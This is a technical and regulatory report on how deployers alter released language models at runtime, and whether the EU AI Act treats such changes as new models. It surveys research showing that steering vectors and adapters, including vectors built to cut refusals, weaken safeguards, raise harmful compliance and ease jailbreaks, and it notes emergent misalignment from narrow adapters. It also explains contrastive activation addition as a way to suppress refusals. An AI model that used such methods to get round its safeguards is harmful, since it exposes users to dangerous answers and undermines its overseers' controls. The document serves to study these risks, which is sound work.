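# Governing changes that deployers make to AI models at runtime

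## Ways to change a released model without retraining it

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its developer trains and releases it, setting the billions of numbers, called weights, that govern its behaviour. Other organisations, called deployers, run the model for their own purposes or for customers, and the people who put questions to it are its users. If the developer has published the weights, the model is called open-weight, and deployers can download it and run it on machines they control. Other deployers use a hosted interface, which sends each question to a model on someone else's servers and returns only the answer.

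A deployer that dislikes some habit of the model need not retrain it. It can rewrite the model's standing instructions, shift the probabilities of particular words, edit the model's internal state while it works, or load a small set of extra trained numbers beside the original ones. All four are runtime modifications: changes to a released model's behaviour, made where it is served, that leave its original weights as they were. They matter for regulation because the developer tested and documented the base model, meaning the model as released, while users deal with whatever the deployer has turned it into. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, puts this as an inequality between the model and the deployed system. An auditor who finds a slant in a chatbot's answers has learned something about the whole system and cannot yet tell which part of it is responsible. (The EU's AI Act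 adds a further legal role, the provider, which a deployer can come to occupy.)

An invented example helps distinguish the techniques. A chain of clinics runs a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model as a triage assistant, which advises patients whether their symptoms need to be seen. Staff find that it refuses too many medication questions. When a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure tablet, the model tells them to see a doctor, although they were asking in order to decide whether they needed to. The staff add a steering vector to make the model refuse less often, and some months later they add an adapter trained on clinic notes. In a variant of the example, the clinics use a closed model through a hosted interface and never hold its weights.

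### Where a deployer can intervene

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies it by large tables of numbers, called weights, and produces a new list, called an activation. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has about 80 layers, and its activation for a single token is a list of 8,192 numbers. The model computes new activations for every token, using the same weights each time.

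At the top of the stack the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The serving software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

| Modification | What changes | Access it needs | Switchable per request? | Trace it leaves |
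|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text the model reads | Hosted interface is enough | Yes | The wording itself |
| Output probabilities | The logits | Hosted interface, if the host offers the setting | Yes | A request setting or serving rule |
| Activation steering | The activations at one or more layers | Downloaded weights and suitable serving software | Yes | A vector file and its settings |
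| Adapter | Small trained matrices beside the weights | Downloaded weights, or a host that accepts adapters | Yes | An adapter file and, usually, a name on the server |

### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer's software places before the user's input. The clinics might use theirs to tell the model that it is talking to adult patients, that it should answer routine questions about over-the-counter doses, and that it should refer anyone with chest pain straight to a nurse. Because the model processes the prompt as text, the prompt takes up space in every request, and users can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

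Plain-language instructions are quick to write and easy to withdraw, but they don't control a model reliably. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt models, points to unstable behaviour when the phrasing or the order of examples changes. Text from a user or a document can also override the deployer's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

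A prompt's wording is the best record that any of the four techniques leaves, if somebody keeps it. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts on its own platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own application code. The clinics in the hosted variant now have a record of what their assistant was told only if their own software history preserves it.

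### Changes to output probabilities

A deployer can also leave the text alone and alter the scores. The simplest form adds a constant δ to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax step:

z′(v) = z(v) + δ

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e^δ, because softmax exponentiates the logits. A token with a 10% chance rises to about 45% if δ is 2, and falls to about 1.5% if δ is −2. OpenAI's hosted interface accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for each token. The extremes should ban a token or force its selection, according to *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a page of OpenAI's software documentation. OpenAI warns that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

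This method is imprecise for the clinics. They could penalise "sorry" and "cannot", but a model can refuse in many other words, and a safe answer about doses sometimes needs "cannot".

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version. The software counts tokens in a labelled collection of texts to find which are typical of, say, elementary-level prose. At each generation step, it adds a fixed bias to the most typical tokens among those the model already rates as likely. On a rewriting task with Llama 3.1 8B, an AI judge found the intended reading level in 84.5% of outputs, compared with 37.1% for prompting. The gap could be much narrower on an ordinary chat model, because the models tested had no instruction training and such models follow prompts poorly. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations, but it does require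 the model's scores at every step, so it can't be implemented by sending a fixed list of biases with a request.

Deployers can also change token probabilities for purposes unrelated to style or refusals. Camargo gives the example of text watermarking, where the serving software shifts token choices into a statistical pattern that a detector can later recognise. Because a probability change adds no words to the prompt, a transcript of the conversation will not show it if the clinics do not log the setting.

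### Activation steering

Steering acts between the input and the output, on the activations. In its basic form the serving software adds a fixed vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, α is the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. A negative α pushes h in the opposite direction. A related technique removes the direction from h by subtracting the part of h that lies along v.

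The vector comes from contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter. One letter stood for the behaviour, the other for its opposite. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the activations at the answer letter in one layer, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over all the pairs:

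v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

N is the number of pairs, p the question, c⁺ and c⁻ the two answers, and a(·) the activation. Whatever the two prompts share tends to cancel, leaving the behaviour. While the model answers, the software adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. The clinics would compute one from medication questions, pairing a refusal with a helpful answer to each, and apply it with a negative α.

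Their results on refusal are directly relevant to the clinics' problem. On 50 test questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. A system prompt against refusing lowered that only to 0.74. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.41. This is an old model and a small test with multiple-choice instead of written answers, but it shows why a deployer might go beyond a prompt when refusals come from the developer's safety training. The clinics' model is much larger, though. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tested the method on the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that it became less effective as the model grew.

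Two teams steering "refusal" can end up with different vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists the choices made before any subtraction: whether to record activations from the prompt, the answer or both, and whether to read the last token or average over all of them. Some teams also rescale v to length one, so an α of 2 may steer with quite different strength in different systems. The right strength also varies with the model. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered several models towards using analogies. Its Gemma 2 models did best at a strength of 1.0 and collapsed beyond it, while Qwen 2.5 was still improving at 2.0. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports from earlier work that even within one model, a fixed strength often suits some inputs and not others. Steering too strongly damages fluency, and steering against refusal may also weaken refusals that the clinics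 want to keep.

Steering requires the weights, or at least control of the machine that runs them. The serving software must also support it, and not all of it does. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, gives no access to internal activations on its own. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this access. A configuration file sets the steering method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector, and an individual request can override these settings. The clinics could therefore steer the model only for medication questions. The steering would not appear in the prompt, so the record of it would be the configuration file, the vector and, if the clinics keep one, a log of overrides.

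This technique overlaps with the previous one more than their formulas suggest. In tests on logical reasoning, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that a learned vector and a bias on the output tokens gave identical accuracy. If v points along the difference between two answer words, adding it amounts to adding a fixed bias to those words. A rule that covered only one of the techniques would therefore sometimes treat the same change differently depending on how it was made.

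### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that the software loads alongside the frozen base model. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Where the model would multiply an input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model computes

h = W₀x + BAx

Training adjusts only A and B, two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. Suppose W₀ is 8,192 by 8,192, a common size in a 70-billion-parameter model. It holds 67,108,864 weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072, which is about 0.2% of the original. If the clinics adapt two such matrices in each of 80 layers, the adapter comes to some 21 million weights. At two bytes a weight that is a file of 42 megabytes, beside 140 gigabytes for the model. (A steering vector for one layer would fit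 in 16 kilobytes.)

Adapter files are small, which makes switching between them easy. Hu and colleagues estimated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. A server can keep one base model and several adapters in memory. On vLLM, a user selects an adapter by name in a request, as though it were a separate model, and the server's model list can show each adapter's base model.

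That name doesn't reliably identify the weights that were used. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* guide describes an option that replaces an adapter's weights while keeping its name. If the clinics retrained their adapter in March and loaded it this way, logs from February and April would show the same name for two different sets of weights. The guide warns that loading adapters into a running server carries security risks and should be used in production only in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

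Adapters are the borderline case among runtime modifications. Someone has to train them, with data and an optimisation procedure, and what they learn from clinic notes may be as lasting as anything the developer taught the model. The adapted layer behaves as if its weight matrix were W₀ + BA, but the developer's file is unchanged, and unloading the adapter restores the base model. Hu and colleagues point out that a deployer can also add BA to W₀ and store the sum, which saves time when the model runs. The merged model gives the same answers as the base model with the adapter loaded, but its weights no longer match the developer's, so it falls outside the definition of a runtime modification used here.

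Training does not clearly separate adapters from steering either, because many recent steering methods learn their interventions from data. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that trains 255 million parameters to steer a model of nine billion. That is far more than the clinics' adapter would have for a model nearly eight times the size. A test based only on whether something was trained, or on how many weights it has, will classify these techniques badly.

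### Fine-tuning and the developer's own updates

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training and may alter every weight. It produces a new file as large as the original, and undoing the change means reloading the original. Full fine-tuning suits changes that should be permanent and general, but it takes more computing and may cause the model to lose abilities it had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

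Whether deployers can fine-tune a hosted model depends on the host, and the option is narrowing. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and on 6 January 2027 it will end new training jobs for its remaining active customers. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft, by contrast, is letting its current customers continue to train two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). If the clinics in the hosted variant came to OpenAI this autumn, they could use a system prompt and, on some models, token biases, but not steering or their own adapters.

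A developer's updates to the base model, or a host's changes to its systems, can undo a deployer's modifications. If the clinics download the weights, they choose when to move to a new version. If they use a hosted model, the developer decides. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Smaller changes to the host's systems can arrive without a new model name, but customers can watch for them using the system fingerprint, a response field that Microsoft documents. Token numbers differ between models, so a list of biases may apply to the wrong words after an update. A steering vector or an adapter fits the activations and weights of the model it was made for, so the clinics would have to make and test both again for a new model.

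### Why deployers use them, and whether steering beats prompting

Deployers usually modify a model at runtime because something is wrong with a service people already depend on. Ko and colleagues argue that taking the model down to retrain it would cause "catastrophic disruption" to those users, and that service providers need to patch it while it runs. Cost is another reason, since a clinic chain can afford an adapter but probably not a full retraining. Deployers may also want a change they can reverse. Ostermann and colleagues recommend steering when a change is conditional or temporary and the deployer wants to preserve the original model, but they concede that the ease of switching steering on and off complicates accountability.

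Studies differ on whether steering works better than a good prompt. Steering did better in the 2023 Llama 2 results, but simple prompting beat the steering methods tested in AxBench, a large benchmark published in 2025. AxBench scores answers from 0 to 2 on whether they express a requested concept while staying fluent and relevant. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075 and a plain difference-of-means vector, the kind the clinics would probably try first, scored 0.322.

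Newer methods have closed that gap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas a constant vector affects them all equally. They trained a steering method to copy the uneven pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas. Jin and colleagues developed the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. For concepts absent from its training, it scored 1.015 on the two-billion-parameter Gemma, against 0.762 for prompting. The lead was smaller on the nine-billion-parameter version, where the scores were 1.113 and 1.091.

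Steering loses that lead when side effects are also measured. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured damage to other abilities and to safety as well as success on the target. No steering method achieved a stronger effect than the paper's main prompting method without more side effects. The paper also tested the smaller Gemma in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its English improvement, while the difference-of-means vector kept only 46%, which is a concern for a clinic with many patients who do not write in English. Steering still has the advantage that a deployer can raise α gradually and reach stronger effects than a prompt produces.

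These comparisons mostly test adding something to a model's output, such as a theme or a style, whereas the clinics want to remove a habit that the developer trained in. For removing a habit, the Llama 2 results still favor the vector, at least at 13 billion parameters. But Yang and colleagues tested nothing larger than nine billion parameters, and prompting improved far more than steering when Jin and colleagues moved to the larger Gemma. If that trend continues up to 70 billion, a better-written system prompt may fix most of the clinics' refusals, and staff should try one before they change the activations.

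## What steering and adapters change besides their target

A side effect is a change in behaviour that the modifier neither sought nor tested for. For example, the clinics add a steering vector so that their triage assistant will answer more medication questions, and staff check that it does. They may not check whether the assistant has also become easier to persuade to explain how to misuse a prescription drug. Because the definition depends on the modifier's tests as well as on the model, a loss that one deployer measures and accepts can be a side effect for another who did not test for it.

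*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, distinguishes efficacy, whether a modification changes the behaviour it targets, from specificity, whether it leaves other behaviour alone. They test specificity at three levels. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Control specificity concerns behaviour close to the target. For example, a model modified to reduce needless refusals should still refuse harmful requests. Robustness concerns whether that related behaviour holds up under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight had checked general abilities, two had checked control, and none had checked robustness.

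### Steering against needless refusals

Their own experiment resembles the clinics' case. They steered four models of two to eight billion parameters to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The examples used to build each vector also included proper refusals of harmful requests, so that steering would not weaken those refusals. The table shows results for difference-in-means, the simplest of the five methods they tried. Each cell gives the scores before and after steering, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

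| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

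Steering halved Llama 3.1 8B's safety score under jailbreaks (last column). A deployer who checked only the other columns would probably have released the steered model, because it answered more harmless questions, still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, and its dip in general knowledge was not statistically significant. The safety score under jailbreaks fell in all four models under all five methods, including one designed to separate needless refusals from proper ones.

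Goyal and Daumé examined the activations to find out why. A jailbreak makes the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one, and the vector pushes the model to answer any request that looks harmless in this way. The clinics could therefore test their assistant carefully on harmful questions without jailbreaks, see it pass, and still give patients a system that is more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

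### Vectors built for harmless purposes

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors on three models of seven to eight billion parameters. One makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests. The other makes it answer in JSON, a data format that other software can read, and unlike the clinics' vector it has nothing to do with refusals. They gave each model 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3 8B complied with 2% of them before the compliance vector was added and 38.5% after. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from 0% to 11.5%.

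The compliance vector was a poor trade-off for Llama 3. The model had refused only 2% of harmless requests without it, so the vector raised helpfulness by two points while raising harmful compliance by 36.5 points. Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. With the compliance vector on, an automated attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 77% to 95%. The later conference version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and reports that they weaken safeguards too.

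Plain refusals collapsed here but mostly held for Goyal and Daumé. The reason may be that Goyal and Daumé set each vector's strength by weighing harmless answers against harmful ones on a validation set. Their use of proper refusals in the training examples seems less likely to be the reason, because they got similar results without them. If the tuning explains the difference, a deployer who considers safety when setting the strength can avoid the worst of the damage, though not the loss under jailbreaks.

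Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in random directions, with no target behavior. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful prompts in the test. Random steering raised the rate of harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Averaged over 1,000 directions, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. At the same strength, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%, so a deployer who checked only ordinary abilities would have missed the problem.

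The same team then tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label. These were about as harmful as random directions, and 817 of them produced at least one harmful answer. The most harmful had innocent labels related to grammar, lists and branding. No single direction produced harmful answers to more than 35 of the 100 prompts, and failures in one category of harm poorly predicted failures in others. Testing with a short list of prompts would therefore miss many harmful directions that a longer list would catch.

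*The Rogue Scalpel* used strong steering, however. On Llama, the added vector was three-quarters as long as the average activation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, limited strength to the range in which the text stayed fluent, and found that random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The two results are compatible, because a small average change in everyday behaviour does not rule out a few failures per hundred harmful prompts. But the figures in *The Rogue Scalpel* are better evidence of what strong steering can do than of what a cautious deployer should expect.

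### Side effects outside safety

Refusals get most of the attention because they are easy to count. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours on three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and could reliably steer around 50 of them per model. For each of these, they varied the steering strength, generated answers to 96 prompts and had another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours. On average, each steering vector shifted between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, small enough to miss in a spot check, and the largest was more than a full point.

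Most of the variation was in whether steered models became more expansive or more terse. Other effects were harder to predict. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects in opposite directions.

Steering can shift a model's political leanings as a side effect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models to make fewer unsupported claims (to "hallucinate" less) and measured how often the models agreed with left- and right-leaning opinions. The shift ranged from 25% to the right in one model to 28% to the left in another. An auditor who found a political slant in a chatbot would be unlikely to suspect a vector that the deployer had labelled an accuracy fix.

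Steering can also make answers less relevant to the user's question. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. Steering matched prompting on personality traits but was far worse at imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 out of 100 against 89.1 for prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting. The steering average seems to include strengths no deployer would choose, because relevance fell steadily as strength rose. The intended trait rose at first and then declined, so past a certain point more strength reduces relevance without increasing the trait.

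The intended effect may not be dependable either. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes each vector's strength once, as a deployer would, and then tests whether the vector controls the behaviour, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the control holds when the prompt changes. On a hallucination task with Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition raised accuracy on the steering objective from 58% to 84%, while a method based on principal components lowered it to 28%. Adding role-playing instructions to the prompt cut the control score for contrastive activation addition from 0.78 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the unsteered model on ordinary prompts. Ding and colleagues call this loss of benefit a failure of robustness, while Goyal and Daumé use the term for a weakening of safeguards. A vector can fail in both ways at once, and a deployer has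 to test for each separately.

### Narrow adapters with broad effects

Adapters can also change behavior they weren't meant to change. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, sometimes begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen 2.5 32B on the same insecure code. Training a rank-32 LoRA adapter produced broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning, which updates all 32 billion weights, did not. Adapter training moved the model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned behaviour, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The full fine-tuning result was an exception, since full fine-tuning has caused emergent misalignment in other experiments. The comparison shows that changing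 fewer weights doesn't guarantee a smaller effect, but not that adapters are generally worse.

The side effects of fine-tuning depend heavily on the training data. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 61% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on examples of hallucination, but only 8% when it was fine-tuned instead on examples of sycophancy, or uncritical agreement with the user.

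The clinics' adapter is trained on clinic notes, which are very different from insecure code or invented facts, so this evidence applies to it only indirectly. But Xiong and colleagues cite 2023 work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data also weakened safeguards. Testing an adapter only on the task it was trained for would miss this kind of damage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a broader test of narrow adapters, which uses 12 combinations of subject and task and then 240 general prompts, with four answers to each.

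### Changes that make a model safer

Side effects can also be improvements. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for a range of traits on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

The effect of steering on jailbreak resistance was hard to predict from a trait's name. Steering towards openness or sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or against LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. Steering against LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so at least part of the apparent safety came from refusing more of everything. For the clinics, that kind of improvement would bring back the unnecessary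 refusals they set out to fix.

Tang and colleagues found larger gains with a different technique. They added a hallucination vector while fine-tuning the model on hallucination examples, so that training would build less of the trait into the weights, and then removed the vector. Because the technique acts during training, it is not a runtime modification. At the highest strength, compliance with harmful requests was 22% instead of 61% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 6.3% instead of 91.2% on Qwen 2.5 14B. General knowledge barely changed. Hallucination, the target, fell much less and stayed at 70% or above. Much of the gain may only have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, and each figure comes from a single run.

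The sycophancy results show the risk of relying on one safety test, since a deployer could have reported the same model as unchanged, safer or less safe depending on the benchmark it chose. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the harmful-compliance rate on the HarmBench benchmark started and ended at 48%. Harmfulness on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

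### Proposed causes and repairs

Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the opening words of an answer. Safety training works largely on those words, and once a model has begun "Sure, here is", it tends to keep complying. When they compared the token probabilities of steered and unsteered models, the gap was widest over the first few tokens and then quickly shrank. A vector that steers a model toward JSON can do harm this way because it makes the answer open with a bracket instead of a refusal.

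They also describe a shrinking safety margin. Suppose the model in effect recognises harmful requests by a score ⟨w, h⟩, which measures how far the activation h points along some direction w, and refuses when the score is high enough. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

⟨w, h⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩

If αv points even slightly against w, the score drops by the same amount for every request, whatever the vector is for. Requests that scored just above the refusal threshold then fall below it. This fits Goyal and Daumé's results well, since a jailbroken request starts closer to the threshold than a plain one. But this account is simplified, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict the danger from the vector alone.

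Li and colleagues think a steering vector's effect on jailbreaks can be at least partly explained by how closely the vector aligns with the model's refusal direction. They extracted this direction from each of six models. In five of them, alignment explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected one kind of jailbreak. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusals, and Korznikov and colleagues found that their harmful features had almost no overlap with it. The studies measured different things, and Li and colleagues' published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, while Ong and colleagues had around 50. A deployer should not take low overlap as evidence that a vector is safe.

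Removing the overlapping part of the vector helps only a little. Li and colleagues typically reduced the effect on jailbreaks by 15% to 25% that way. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did better by searching for the harmful component instead of assuming they knew it. They look for a direction r of length one and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

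v* = v − (r·v)r

An optimiser chooses r so that the model refuses harmful requests at least as often as it does without steering, while limiting how much steering effect is lost and how many more harmless requests are refused. On Qwen 2.5 14B, jailbreaks succeeded 9.0% of the time without steering, 26.8% with the original vectors and 7.5% with the repaired ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 1.5%, 12.5% and 2.3%. The repaired vectors' average effect on each model was between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, and the repair also worked against types of jailbreak not used in the optimisation.

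This is the best evidence that steering's side effects can be avoided, but it may not help the clinics much. Li and Kasneci repaired vectors for traits unrelated to refusals, such as power-seeking and self-awareness. The clinics' vector is meant to reduce refusals, so the component that causes the damage may be largely the same one that reduces refusals. Goyal and Daumé tested this harder case, and none of their safeguards preserved robustness.

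### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2023 and early 2025. The clinics' model has 70 billion, and few results exist at that scale. Korznikov and colleagues tested random steering directions on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their detailed figures come from models a tenth of that size.

Li and colleagues' work on the Qwen 2.5 family offers the best comparison across model sizes. Under one simple jailbreak, steering changed the success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, 8.2 at 7 billion, 15.6 at 14 billion and 17.9 at 32 billion. Under another, the effect peaked at 20.6 points in the 14-billion model and fell to 12.7 in the largest. The problem does not appear to go away in larger models and may get worse.

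In the earlier work on Llama 2, steering's intended effect weakened as models grew to 70 billion parameters. If both trends hold, the clinics would need stronger steering to get the same benefit, on a model that is more sensitive to steering, though none of these studies tested that combination.

Outside researchers cannot run these tests on closed models because they cannot access the models' activations. The experiments also tested models without the separate input and output filters that a deployed assistant may have. Such filters would stop some of the harmful answers counted here.

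### Whether size, purpose or cost predicts the effect

The size of a modification is a poor guide for a regulator who wants to separate risky changes from trivial ones before testing. The JSON vector for Llama 2 7B holds only 4,096 numbers for each layer it acts on, in a model with about seven billion weights. The insecure-code adapter did more damage than full fine-tuning on the same data, although an adapter trains fewer weights. Bas and Novak tried another measure of size, the distance between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector. It did not predict even the vector's intended effect (the correlation across 50 behaviours was −0.045).

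Steering strength (α) is more informative, but only for one vector on one model. Raising α usually increases the vector's effect, but even then the trend can reverse. In Tang and colleagues' hallucination experiment on Llama, harmful compliance fell to 14.5% as α increased, then rose back to 22%.

A modification's stated purpose is also a poor guide to its harm. A formatting vector weakened refusals, while a vector against LGBTQ rights strengthened them. Cost is a poor guide too, since a random direction takes no data or training to produce and full fine-tuning is the most expensive option. A rule that exempted modifications for being small, inexpensive or well meant would let through several of the most harmful ones described here. It would also take up regulators' time with expensive changes that turned out to be harmless.

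Ong and colleagues offer a partial substitute for testing. Their method uses 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, produced without steering, to learn how a change at one layer carries through to later layers and which behaviours it is likely to affect. For the effects it ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That is accurate enough to help a deployer decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

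Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests, with and without it, whenever someone changes the vector, the layers it is applied to or its strength. The clinics would therefore repeat the tests if someone changed α from −1 to −1.5 because patients were still complaining about refusals.

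## When a modified model counts as a new model

The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. A system is the working product. Under Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The clinics therefore downloaded a model, with 70 billion parameters, and the triage assistant their patients use is a system containing it.

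### Separate duties for models and systems

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Only the Commission enforces the duties on models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

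The Act sets heavy duties for systems meant for uses it classifies as high-risk, and little more than transparency duties for other systems.

If a steering vector changes the model, the clinics that use it may become providers of a new model and have to answer to the European Commission for it. If the vector changes only the system, the developer keeps the duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis published in December 2025, that the EU AI Act's article on substantial modification mentions high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. On a narrow reading, a company that modifies an ordinary chatbot might take on no new duties.

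The clinics could not avoid a provider's duties by keeping the modified model to themselves. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds it into a publicly available chatbot or uses it internally for work essential to a service.

### Which modifications change the model

The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 definitions from regulators and standards bodies, and found that many left the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose their own definitions, based on a description by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording influenced the Act. They draw three criteria from it for whether something belongs to the model. It must be a core component that the system needs to produce answers, its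 parameters must change during training, and those parameters must usually stay fixed after deployment.

They then simplify these to two conditions: the thing must be a component of the system and consist of trained parameters. They also count the model's architecture, meaning the exact operations that apply those parameters to an input.

A user's prompt fails the test because it is data passing through the system. A system prompt also fails because it is text with no trained parameters, though it can be an important part of the system's configuration. Temperature fails because it is a setting, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Activations fail because they are temporary results that disappear once the computation is done. A LoRA adapter passes because it is a stored set of trained parameters that works only with the base model. On this view, the clinics change the model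 when they load their adapter, even though the developer's file stays the same.

Sun and colleagues do not list steering vectors. Their reason for excluding activations doesn't apply to a steering vector, which is a file that persists from one request to the next. Whether the vector contains trained parameters depends on how it was made. The 255-million-parameter steering method that Jin and colleagues trained would count as part of the model, but the clinics' vector would not, because it is an average of differences computed without training.

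Even the simple vector is harder to classify when architecture is considered. Adding αv at some layer inserts an operation into the computation, and Sun and colleagues define a model to include its operations. Many neural-network layers already add a constant, called a bias, to their output. If the serving software adds αv for every token, the effect is the same as replacing a bias b with b + αv. A deployer could store the vector that way, and Sun and colleagues count biases as weights. Whether the model counts as changed would then depend on which file held the numbers, even though the behaviour would be the same.

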